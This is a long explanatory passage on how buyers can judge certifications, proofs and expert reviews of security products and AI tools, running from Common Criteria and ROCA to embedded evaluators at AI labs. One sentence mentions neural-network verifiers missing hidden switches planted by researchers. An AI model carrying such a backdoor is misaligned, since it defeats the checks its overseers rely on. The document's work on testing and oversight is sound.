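Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reports that Microsoft announced an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002 and promoted it heavily. Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, received many messages asking what the certificate meant. He replied in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that the level alone means nothing useful, because it expresses confidence that a product meets a set of requirements without identifying them. A high level for software that paints the screen red is no help to a customer who needs software that paints it black.

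The requirements for Windows 2000 came mostly from the Controlled Access Protection Profile. Page 9 limits the profile to "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" and to accidental or casual attempts to get around security. It excludes determined, well-funded attackers. Shapiro took this to mean that customers should not connect the computer to the internet, use email on it, or install software from anyone they did not trust completely, though most offices bought Windows to do all three.

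The certificate also applied only to Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further patch. A customer who installed a later security fix was no longer running the certified version, and one who refused the fix to keep that version would have been less safe.

Shapiro overstated one point when he wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. The current standard has evaluators look at a subset of the implementation. He was also developing a competing operating system, which he expected to reach EAL7. But he acknowledged that no more complete profile for operating systems existed and that commercial Unix systems were no better, so Microsoft had not picked an unusually easy profile. Anyone can confirm his main point without expertise by reading page 9 and comparing its assumptions with their own office.

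### A flaw in certified chips

In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced a more serious failure, a flaw known as ROCA in a software library for security chips made by the German company Infineon. The chips were in identity cards, laptops and other devices, and many had high-level certificates.

The flaw concerned RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing data. An RSA public key contains a very large number N, the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can work out the primes from N can sign documents in the owner's name. If a program chooses the primes well, nobody can work them out in practice.

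Finding large primes takes a small chip a long time, so Infineon used a shortcut called Fast Prime, which left a pattern in the keys. Bernstein and Lange (2017) explain in *Reconstructing ROCA* that dividing a properly generated N by 37 can leave any of 36 remainders, but an Infineon key always left 1, 10 or 26. When they divided by the product of five small primes (2, 11, 37, 97 and 331), they found only six possible remainders, compared with more than 11 million for proper keys. So many restrictions of this kind applied at once that an attacker could search through the remaining possibilities.

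According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take an average of 50 years on one processor, or about a month on 600. Estonia had 750,000 identity cards, which citizens could use to vote online. Bernstein and Lange quote an official assurance that large-scale vote fraud was inconceivable because it would cost too much, apparently based on an estimate of €80,000 a card. Bernstein and Lange thought the actual cost was thousands of times lower. Estonia blocked the affected keys from 3 November.

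BSI (2015) certified one of the affected chips at EAL6 and reported that it resisted attackers with high attack potential. The certification report describes the chip as suitable for almost any highly secure application (p. 13). But according to its section on cryptography, the strength of the algorithms "was not rated". A table in that section shows whether each cryptographic function it lists reaches a certain security level. The entry for RSA covers "only modular exponentiation part", the arithmetic that encrypts or signs with an existing key. The table has no entry for generating RSA keys, where the flaw was.

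Infineon wrote that BSI had certified Fast Prime as part of the library and that nobody had discovered mathematical weaknesses during certification. A customer could easily have taken this to mean that experts had looked for such weaknesses and found none. Bernstein and Lange ask whether BSI never requested a justification for the algorithm, or received a faulty one and failed to notice. Readers of the public report cannot tell, because the full security target and the laboratory's technical report are confidential. The researchers who discovered the flaw also criticized the certification rules for giving credit when a design is hard for attackers to obtain, which encourages manufacturers to keep their designs secret.

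A non-expert could not have predicted ROCA from the 2015 report. But a procurement officer could have listed the functions the new identity card would use, checked them against the table, and asked Infineon why RSA key generation was missing.

After the flaw became public, BSI (2018) issued a new certificate for the chip. In the report, BSI now rated RSA key generation, but only for a new version of the library. Customers could still order the certified chip with the old version. The old version was not necessarily dangerous, because the flaw did not affect encryption or signatures with keys generated elsewhere. But both versions had the same certificate number and EAL6 rating, so a buyer who checked only those would not have known which library was on the chip.

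EUCLEAK, another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, became public in 2024 after going unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. It let an attacker with physical access to a device extract a secret signing key. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by BSI apparently had the flaw and needed recertification with updated software.

### Thousands of certificates compared

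ROCA and EUCLEAK became famous because they were serious, so they are weak evidence about ordinary certified products. Janovsky and colleagues, a team that includes two of ROCA's discoverers, wrote software that collects all Common Criteria certificates and checks them against the US government's database of known vulnerabilities. In their 2023 data, 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (7%) matched at least one vulnerability.

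The true shares are probably higher. Smart-card companies, for example, rarely report flaws to that database, so the researchers left smart cards out of most of their analysis. But about one in nine of the matches they checked by hand was wrong, and the database also includes flaws in parts of a product that the evaluation excluded, although most customers would want to know about those too.

About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The other 41% were public before the certificate's date, but laboratories didn't necessarily overlook them all. Some vendors may already have installed a fix, and the public documents often don't make clear whether they had. The most common kinds of flaw, led by memory errors called buffer overflows, were much the same as in open-source software.

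Janovsky and colleagues found almost no relationship between a product's level and its number of vulnerabilities. The correlation was −0.02, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Products with higher levels did tend to have less severe vulnerabilities, with a correlation of −0.28. The researchers call correlations of this size strong, but many statisticians would call them weak or moderate. A high level therefore gives buyers some reason to expect less severe vulnerabilities, but the correlation doesn't prove that stricter evaluation makes products safer. Vendors may choose higher levels for simpler products, or for those they already build more carefully.

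The project also found examples of how a vendor can narrow a certificate's scope. The report for a Norwegian certificate of a network camera assumes that attackers "have no chance" to connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network connection. A shop that puts the camera on the same network as its customers' phones gets no assurance from that certificate.

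Vendors can make small changes to a certified product without a full new evaluation. The researchers read 25 notices of such changes for products with known vulnerabilities. One vendor told customers to leave a vulnerable feature switched off. Another took three years to fix three flaws that were already public when the product received its certificate. Several vendors argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated part of the product, but gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

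Products also inherit flaws from their components. In June 2017, four months before ROCA was announced publicly, an Austrian organization sent EU governments a warning that named two affected products. Estonia did not realize that the warning concerned its identity cards, which contained a different certified chip with the same faulty library, and learned of the problem only in September. Using the sec-certs software, the researchers linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found another 119 that referred to one of those 16. A buyer with a list of a product's components and their version numbers can search it for a faulty library within minutes of a warning.

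### What the European scheme has changed

In February 2025 the European Union began to apply EUCC, a common scheme that replaces national ones such as Germany's. It still uses Common Criteria, but groups certificates into two broad levels, "substantial" and "high", according to how thoroughly the laboratory has looked for vulnerabilities. Vendors must monitor their certified products for new vulnerabilities and analyse the effects of any they find. Authorities can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the vendor fails to do so.

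This addresses some of the problems that Janovsky and colleagues describe, though less of it is new in Germany. BSI's 2015 certificate was already valid for only five years and required Infineon to report vulnerabilities immediately. It also required the company to give any customer the certification report, the security target and the user guidance, so buyers should not accept a certificate without these documents.

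The basic arrangement has not changed. BSI's *EUCC-3087-2026-02-0001* (2026) certifies an Infineon chip at level "high" with an EAL6 package, and Infineon, the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik and BSI have the same roles as in 2015. BSI's *EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026) covers a line of Infineon chips whose BSI number marks it as the seventh version, so established products have moved into the new scheme. Outside Europe, the countries in the Common Criteria agreement recognize the first certificate only up to EAL2, plus its procedures for fixing flaws. The scheme is too new to show whether its certified products have fewer vulnerabilities.

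### When a proof may replace a test in aviation

Common Criteria lets a vendor choose how much of a product to have evaluated. Aviation gives developers less choice. Authorities accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as a way to show that flight software is fit for use, and it requires more evidence when a failure could cause more harm. Developers of the most critical software must link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also find and explain any code that no requirement calls for.

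A supplement called DO-333 allows formal proof to replace some of the tests if the developer meets certain conditions. One is that the method of proof must be sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when the property might be false, though it may return "unknown". The neural-network verifiers that missed the switches hidden by Szász and colleagues would not meet this condition for the hardware that triggered those switches.

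The developer must also state and justify every assumption. If a proof about the drug-dosing tool assumes that patients' records are complete, DO-333 would require a reason to believe they are, such as the results of an audit. Finally, if developers rely on a verification tool's results instead of doing the check another way, they must provide evidence that the tool works, a process known as tool qualification. The evidence must be stronger where an error in the tool could do more harm.

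Even then, developers must still run some tests on the computer that will fly, because a proof about source code does not cover how the software runs on that computer. These conditions are strict but realistic. Airbus had replaced some tests of small pieces of A380 software with proofs before the supplement existed. A hospital could set the same conditions for a vendor that wants to substitute a proof for part of a trial.

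Neural networks do not fit this system well. A few inputs may exercise every line of the program that runs a network, because the network's behavior depends mainly on its numbers rather than on those lines. Nobody can link an individual number to a requirement.

In 2019 the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE formed a joint group to develop a standard for machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. The drafts concentrate on models that developers train on labelled examples and freeze before installation, so they leave out systems that keep learning in use. A vendor that cites the standard should give the edition and its status, because following a draft does not amount to an authority's approval.

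### A proof with its assumptions in public

The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system core, show how a vendor can publish the limits of a proof. On their website, they explain what the proof implies and what it assumes, mostly in ordinary English. These assumptions are a large part of what users must take on trust. They include that the processor works as its manual describes, that the short sections of hand-written assembly code are correct, and that the start-up code leaves the system in the right state. The developers also explain that the proof does not rule out timing leaks, in which a program infers a secret from how long another program takes.

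One of the assumptions concerns devices such as network cards, which can often write to a computer's memory without involving the processor. A faulty or hostile card could overwrite the core's own data, and the proof does not rule this out. An engineer who reads this assumption knows to disable such access or restrict it with other hardware, and a buyer can check that this has been done.

The seL4 project also lists the processors and settings for which each proof holds. A supplier can truthfully say that its product "contains seL4" while using a version with no proof, so the buyer should compare the supplier's processor and settings with the list. Publishing these details and the proofs' assumptions lets outsiders challenge specific claims, though it does not make the assumptions true.

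### A government guide to one kind of guarantee

In March 2025 the American standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226). It is one of the few official guides to judging a mathematical guarantee in a product. In differential privacy, a smaller value of the parameter ε means stronger protection.

The guide arranges its questions as a pyramid. The top covers the terms of the guarantee, including ε and what it protects. The middle covers things that can undermine the guarantee, such as software errors, poor security and misplaced trust in whoever holds the data. The bottom covers how an organization collects the data. Each layer depends on those beneath it, so a very small ε gives little protection if thieves can copy the original records. A buyer who can't assess the algorithm can still ask who has access to the data.

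The guide also describes "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in applying the mathematics. One concerns the unit of privacy. Suppose a hospital publishes statistics with an ε of 0.5, but the guarantee protects each visit instead of each patient. One visit can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 1.65. For a patient with 20 visits, the values of ε add up to 10, and the factor can be as high as 22,000. The brochure could say "ε = 0.5" whether the guarantee protects visits or patients. Another hazard is rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The proof assumes exact numbers, so rounding can reveal information that the guarantee is supposed to hide.

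Apple's early use of differential privacy shows why a vendor must state the parameter. In 2016 Apple announced that it would use the method when collecting data such as the emojis people typed, but it did not publish the parameter, ε. Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues worked it out by examining the software on Macs, and published *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* in 2017. They found that ε was 1 or 2 for each piece of data. But a Mac could send several pieces a day, so the total could reach 16, and the allowance reset every day.

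An ε of 2 limits the factor to about 7, while an ε of 16 allows it to reach nearly 9 million, which for most purposes is no protection. Apple disputed the findings and objected to adding up the values for different kinds of data. The total is a worst case, and most users may have lost much less privacy. Apple later published its parameters for several features. Still, customers had spent a year with a guarantee whose strength they could not know, and specialists had to recover a number that Apple could easily have published.

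Claims about AI can have the same omission. "Proven robust to small changes" has no definite meaning until the vendor says how small. In the competition problems for image-recognition transformers, the limit was 1/255 of the range of each colour, too little for most people to notice. A proof with that limit does not cover a sticker on a road sign. A buyer should also ask whether the number applies to one use, one day or the life of the contract.

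### Applying this to AI models

A fixed component of an AI product can go through much the same certification process as a smart card. Suppose the drug-dosing tool has a small separate program that blocks any proposal above 4 grams of paracetamol a day. Its developers can specify the program completely, an independent laboratory can evaluate a named version, and the program might not change for years.

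The model that proposes the doses is harder to certify. If an evaluation takes nine months and the vendor releases a new model every two, the certificate will apply to a model that is four releases old. The usual exception for minor changes helps little. Engineers can often show that changing one function in ordinary software does not affect the others, but further training can alter numbers throughout a model and change its answers on unrelated subjects. A retrained model should therefore count as a new version, however small the vendor considers the change. The vendor could keep the evaluated model available unchanged while evaluators examine its successor. This delays improvements, including safety fixes, so the hospital would need a procedure for urgent updates.

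The need for a complete specification is a bigger obstacle. DO-178C assumes that developers can write down what the software should do in every situation, and nobody can do that for a general-purpose assistant. Common Criteria would permit a certificate anyway, because the vendor can make the security target as narrow as it likes. A company could have its chatbot's login system evaluated at a high assurance level and then advertise a "certified AI assistant". Buyers can guard against this by checking whether the certification report's description of the evaluated product includes the model.

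For the dosing tool, the description would cover only the program that enforces the limit. The list of assumptions should then include that no proposal can reach a patient's chart without passing through that program. The hospital's own staff can test this before using the tool by entering a 40-gram proposal for an invented patient through every screen and connection that leads to the chart.

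## How well expert review has served those who rely on it

A hospital's own staff can test the software by typing a 40-gram dose into every screen, but they need experts to judge whether the proof and the test results support the vendor's claim. Few buyers can appoint a full panel of experts, so most rely on reviewers someone else picked. A buyer should know who picked the reviewers, who paid them, what they could see and whether they could publish. These facts vary widely across four well-documented cases.

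| Review | Who picked the reviewers | Who paid | What they could see | What the public saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis committee on reactor risk, 1977–78 | The US nuclear regulator | The regulator | The full study and its authors | The whole review |
| Advisory committees on new drugs | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA | Summaries by the company and by FDA staff | Most of the papers, the debate and the votes |
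| Adviser on the Nimrod safety case | The Ministry of Defence | The ministry | The manufacturer's reports | Nothing until a fatal crash |
| Boeing staff who approved parts of the 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing's internal documents | Very little until two fatal crashes |

### A risk estimate that a regulator disowned

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, traced the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated a probability for each step, and arrived at a total of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Most people read only the executive summary, where the team estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 people, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many. The comparison left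 out deaths from cancers that would appear years later.

After criticism in Congress, the Commission appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. They included Frank von Hippel, a public critic of the study, and a researcher from the electricity industry's own institute. Their 1978 report praised the method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty of its results. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They considered the summary a poor description of the study and found that the team had sometimes evaded good objections from earlier reviewers.

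In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable, but it kept the methods. Two months later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread the situation, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks of this kind as an important route to a meltdown. The study was therefore a useful guide to what needed fixing, even though its overall risk figure was unreliable. A buyer who receives a single failure probability should ask the reviewer to compare the summary with the full analysis and replace the number with a range.

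The Commission had sponsored the study, and it also chose and paid the reviewers, who still gave it unwelcome findings. Putting a known critic on the panel and publishing the full review probably protected the reviewers' independence.

### Votes on new drugs

The FDA consults committees of outside doctors, statisticians and patient representatives on difficult decisions about drugs. The company presents the evidence to the committee, and so do the FDA's staff, who can reanalyze the raw trial data. The committee then votes in public, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

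Daval and colleagues (2023, *JAMA Health Forum*) compared the votes of FDA advisory committees from 2010 to 2021 with the agency's decisions. The FDA acted in line with 88% of the votes. It approved 97% of the new drugs that the committees had favoured, and about a third of those they had voted down. The high rate of agreement does not show that the committees were right, because the FDA picks their members and writes the questions they vote on.

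Financial ties seem to have a limited effect on votes. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) studied about 1,400 committee members who served between 1997 and 2011. Those with a tie only to the company whose drug was under review had a 63% chance of voting for it, compared with 52% for members in general. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. The ties may not have caused the votes, since companies may hire experts who already like their products. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 meetings and found that excluding members with conflicts would have narrowed many majorities but reversed none.

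Reviewers can also be rewarded after a review. In 2018 the journal *Science* traced payments to 107 doctors who had voted on drugs. Over about four years, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in income or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. A disclosure form signed on the day of a review can't reveal such payments, so a buyer's contract with a reviewer should also rule out work for the vendor for a year or two afterwards.

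Expert advisers' public votes are useful to buyers even when the regulator ignores them. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 advisers whether the main trial of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, showed that it worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2021, and three advisers resigned. But buyers knew from the vote that the evidence was in dispute. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and the manufacturer abandoned it in 2024.

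### A safety case that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The Ministry of Defence had hired another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet had given the ministry the impression that the work was complete. People on all sides assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. QinetiQ's representative approved the work without challenge at the handover meeting, and the company later signed it off without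 having read the reports.

The arrangement was sound in principle, since the customer chose and paid the adviser. But the ministry apparently never asked which reports QinetiQ had read. It also failed to count the hazards still marked "open", a check that needed no engineering knowledge. Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be short, easy to understand and, where possible, written by the operators. For the drug-dosing tool, the hospital's pharmacists and nurses should at least write the list of things that could go wrong.

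### Approval by the manufacturer's own staff

American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate approval work to a manufacturer's employees, who are supposed to do it on the regulator's behalf. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after MCAS acted each time on a false reading from a single sensor. The crashes killed 346 people in total.

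During development, Boeing made MCAS, a flight control system on the 737 MAX, about four times as powerful, allowing it to move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. A joint review by aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to include this change, and that the FAA did not properly understand the system. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived an FAA group about MCAS. A House committee investigation also described a 2016 survey of Boeing staff who did certification work delegated by the FAA, in which 39% said they perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

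Delegation has a serious defence. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on them. The agency's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the FAA would need 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the people who do the delegated work, and made it unlawful for managers to interfere with them. An AI vendor's internal safety team is in much the same position as Boeing's delegated staff. It may do excellent work, but a buyer should ask who can dismiss its members and whether anyone outside the company would learn of a late change to the design.

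### An experiment in who picks and pays

Unlike these cases, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what would have happened under different rules. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for some factories but not others.

From 1996, Gujarat required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Auditors had to be recertified every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. An honest audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant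 in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing the readings.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and chose about half of them at random for a new system, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
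- Engineers from independent colleges visited without warning and repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more (52,500 rupees, compared with 35,000 for the least accurate).

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone would check. The auditors had reported dust from boiler chimneys above the legal limit at only 7% of these plants, but the engineers found it above the limit at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, although honest readings should fall on both sides of it.

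| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Many firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, and the same firm tended to report more honestly under the new one, so better auditors do not seem to explain the improvement.

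About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting 0.21 standard deviations less than the others, and the dirtiest plants had improved most. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the owners expected the regulator to receive accurate reports. The regulator had real power, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

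The researchers introduced the four parts together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, though other evidence suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped. They also warn that the result may not apply to other industries. AI differs in two ways that matter. Two experts can honestly disagree about whether a safety argument is convincing, which is harder to resolve than a doubtful chimney reading that an engineer can check with the same instrument a few days later. And an AI company that receives a bad report may face no regulator with comparable powers.

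Even so, this is the best available evidence on how to organize paid review, and buyers can copy much of the arrangement. Ten hospitals considering the same tool could pay into a common fund, pick the reviewer at random from a list of qualified firms, and have a second firm repeat a random fifth of the checks. If the reviewer invented ten results, the second firm would have an 89% chance of checking at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

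### How much an AI audit can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions, because even a model the company never releases can cause harm. They grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

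| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly judge one system. | The best current practice, recommended as a minimum |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and look at risks across the company. | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes. | Not yet feasible |
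| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company. | Not yet feasible |

Like the evaluation levels for security products, these levels measure how thoroughly a product was examined, not how safe it is. By this account, no current audit could rule out the kind of deceit that Volkswagen practised. A vendor who cites an audit should be able to state its level, its date and the conditions under which its conclusions lapse. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

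Several of them work for organizations that carry out such audits and would benefit from demand for this work. But they propose rules that would restrict their own trade, such as requiring auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between jobs in industry and auditing. They also want a body modelled on the one that has supervised American accounting firms since 2002, which would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

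### What Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders see

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing cannot reveal problems that arise earlier, while a company is training the model or using it internally. In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees.

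Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun work under these terms. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require METR to remove kinds of information that the two agreed on in advance, according to a Ukrainian account of the announcement, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

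OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Two of them have published their terms in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
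|---|---|---|---|
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and their records |
| What the company may keep out of the report | Narrow categories such as customer data, legal advice and model design | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models in internal use only |
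| What the assessor may reveal about the limits | Whether it thinks the removals were justified | How the removals affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how that mattered |

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that OpenAI's terms fall well short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

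Another restriction, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bars Apollo Research from publishing what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects the company from gossip, but it also makes it harder for insiders to expose problems by talking to outsiders, as they did at Theranos. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and a buyer who sees such a statement should ask OpenAI about it directly. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose all four assessors well. He is glad that OpenAI is getting Goodfire's help but compares Goodfire's role to contract work. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so a buyer should not count its work as an audit.

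The terms have still improved. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. In October, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets.

A British parliamentary committee soon ran into the limits of the new terms. METR had reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, but the published report left out some confidential passages. The committee's chair wrote to the company about them on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not provide the passages because they might help other AI developers. She accepted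 that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off.

Readers who can't see redacted passages can still ask how much they matter. METR (2026) addressed this question in its review of an earlier Anthropic report by examining each of five redactions. It objected to the label on one and judged that publishing the passages would harm Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, includes one sentence near the top stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. Buyers should look for such a statement in any redacted report and ask for one if it is missing.

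### Auditors by the end of December

Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. In early 2027, a buyer will therefore learn little from the mere fact that a company has an external auditor, and should ask for the auditor's terms.

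Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, but has acknowledged the problem of payment and says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Apart from having its computing costs covered, Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but an unpaid assessor may still want the company to invite it back.

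### Licensed verifiers and the referee problem

Some American legislators want to write private review into law. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the leading model, in which the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private organizations, called verifiers, to certify that developers meet them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire verifiers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully shield it from liability. A California bill that offered developers protection from lawsuits failed.

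Supporters of private verification argue that officials understand advanced AI less well than the companies do, and that rules written today will soon be out of date. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology, and that competition should push them to keep their standards current. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed this idea as "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses the verifiers and holds them to account.

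One objection in the essay is that developers would normally choose and pay their verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. Evidence from Gujarat supports this, because strong competition among licensed auditors there drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. The experiment also suggests that the state could keep licensed verifiers but assign them at random and pay them from a levy on developers. That would not work if only two or three organizations were competent to do the job, because developers would soon know which were lenient and which were strict, and each would lobby to influence the assignment.

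### Insurance as a check

The essay's own remedy is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect carefully. One precedent is the Hartford Steam Boiler company, which has insured American boilers since 1866 and employs engineers to inspect them.

Insurance also gives an outsider a number to compare with the vendor's. Suppose the vendor says its tool has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a $50 million claim. The average yearly loss would be $500. If an insurer wants $50,000 a year for that cover, it is charging a hundred times as much as the vendor's figure implies. Overheads, profit and caution about a new product explain some of the difference, but the buyer could reasonably ask the insurer how it arrived at the price.

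Insurers provide a weaker check as the possible harm grows. An insurer that will pay at most $100 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $100 million or $10 billion, so it has little reason to study the larger disaster. When private insurers would not cover the worst nuclear accidents, Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957. Insurers also have few past claims to help them estimate the risk of a very rare failure. They pay only if someone traces the harm and wins a claim, so a dosing tool that slightly harmed many patients might never cost its insurer anything.

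Brundage and colleagues note that insurers have asked governments to decide whether they may exclude AI risks from their policies. A vendor's insurance may therefore not cover the failure the buyer is worried about. The buyer should read the exclusions and the payment limit, and ask whether the insurer tested the product or only sent the vendor a questionnaire. Insurance seems a useful check on moderate, traceable losses, such as harm from a wrong dose, but it cannot replace review where the fear is a catastrophe.

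### Reviewing a safety case

The safety case for the dosing tool rests on three smaller claims, each with its own evidence: a proof rules out paracetamol overdoses, a trial found few other errors, and a pharmacist checks every proposal.

Before looking at the evidence, a reviewer should ask whether the tool would be safe enough if all three smaller claims were true. It might not be, since a dose within the limit can still be too high for a patient with liver disease. The reviewer should therefore check whether the trial and the pharmacist cover that case.

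The reviewer next examines the evidence for each claim. The pharmacist's check is probably the weakest part here, because people who see a tool give the right answer hundreds of times tend to stop looking closely. The vendor should have measured how many planted errors pharmacists catch after a month of using the tool. The reviewer should also look for evidence that the vendor left out, such as incidents at other hospitals, abandoned trials and hazards still marked "open".

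Small doubts add up. If a case depends on 12 claims and the reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all of them hold is about 54% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 40% if they are not. A reviewer who is fairly confident in each claim may have little reason to be confident in the conclusion. The vendor can strengthen the case by adding protections that work even when another part of it fails.

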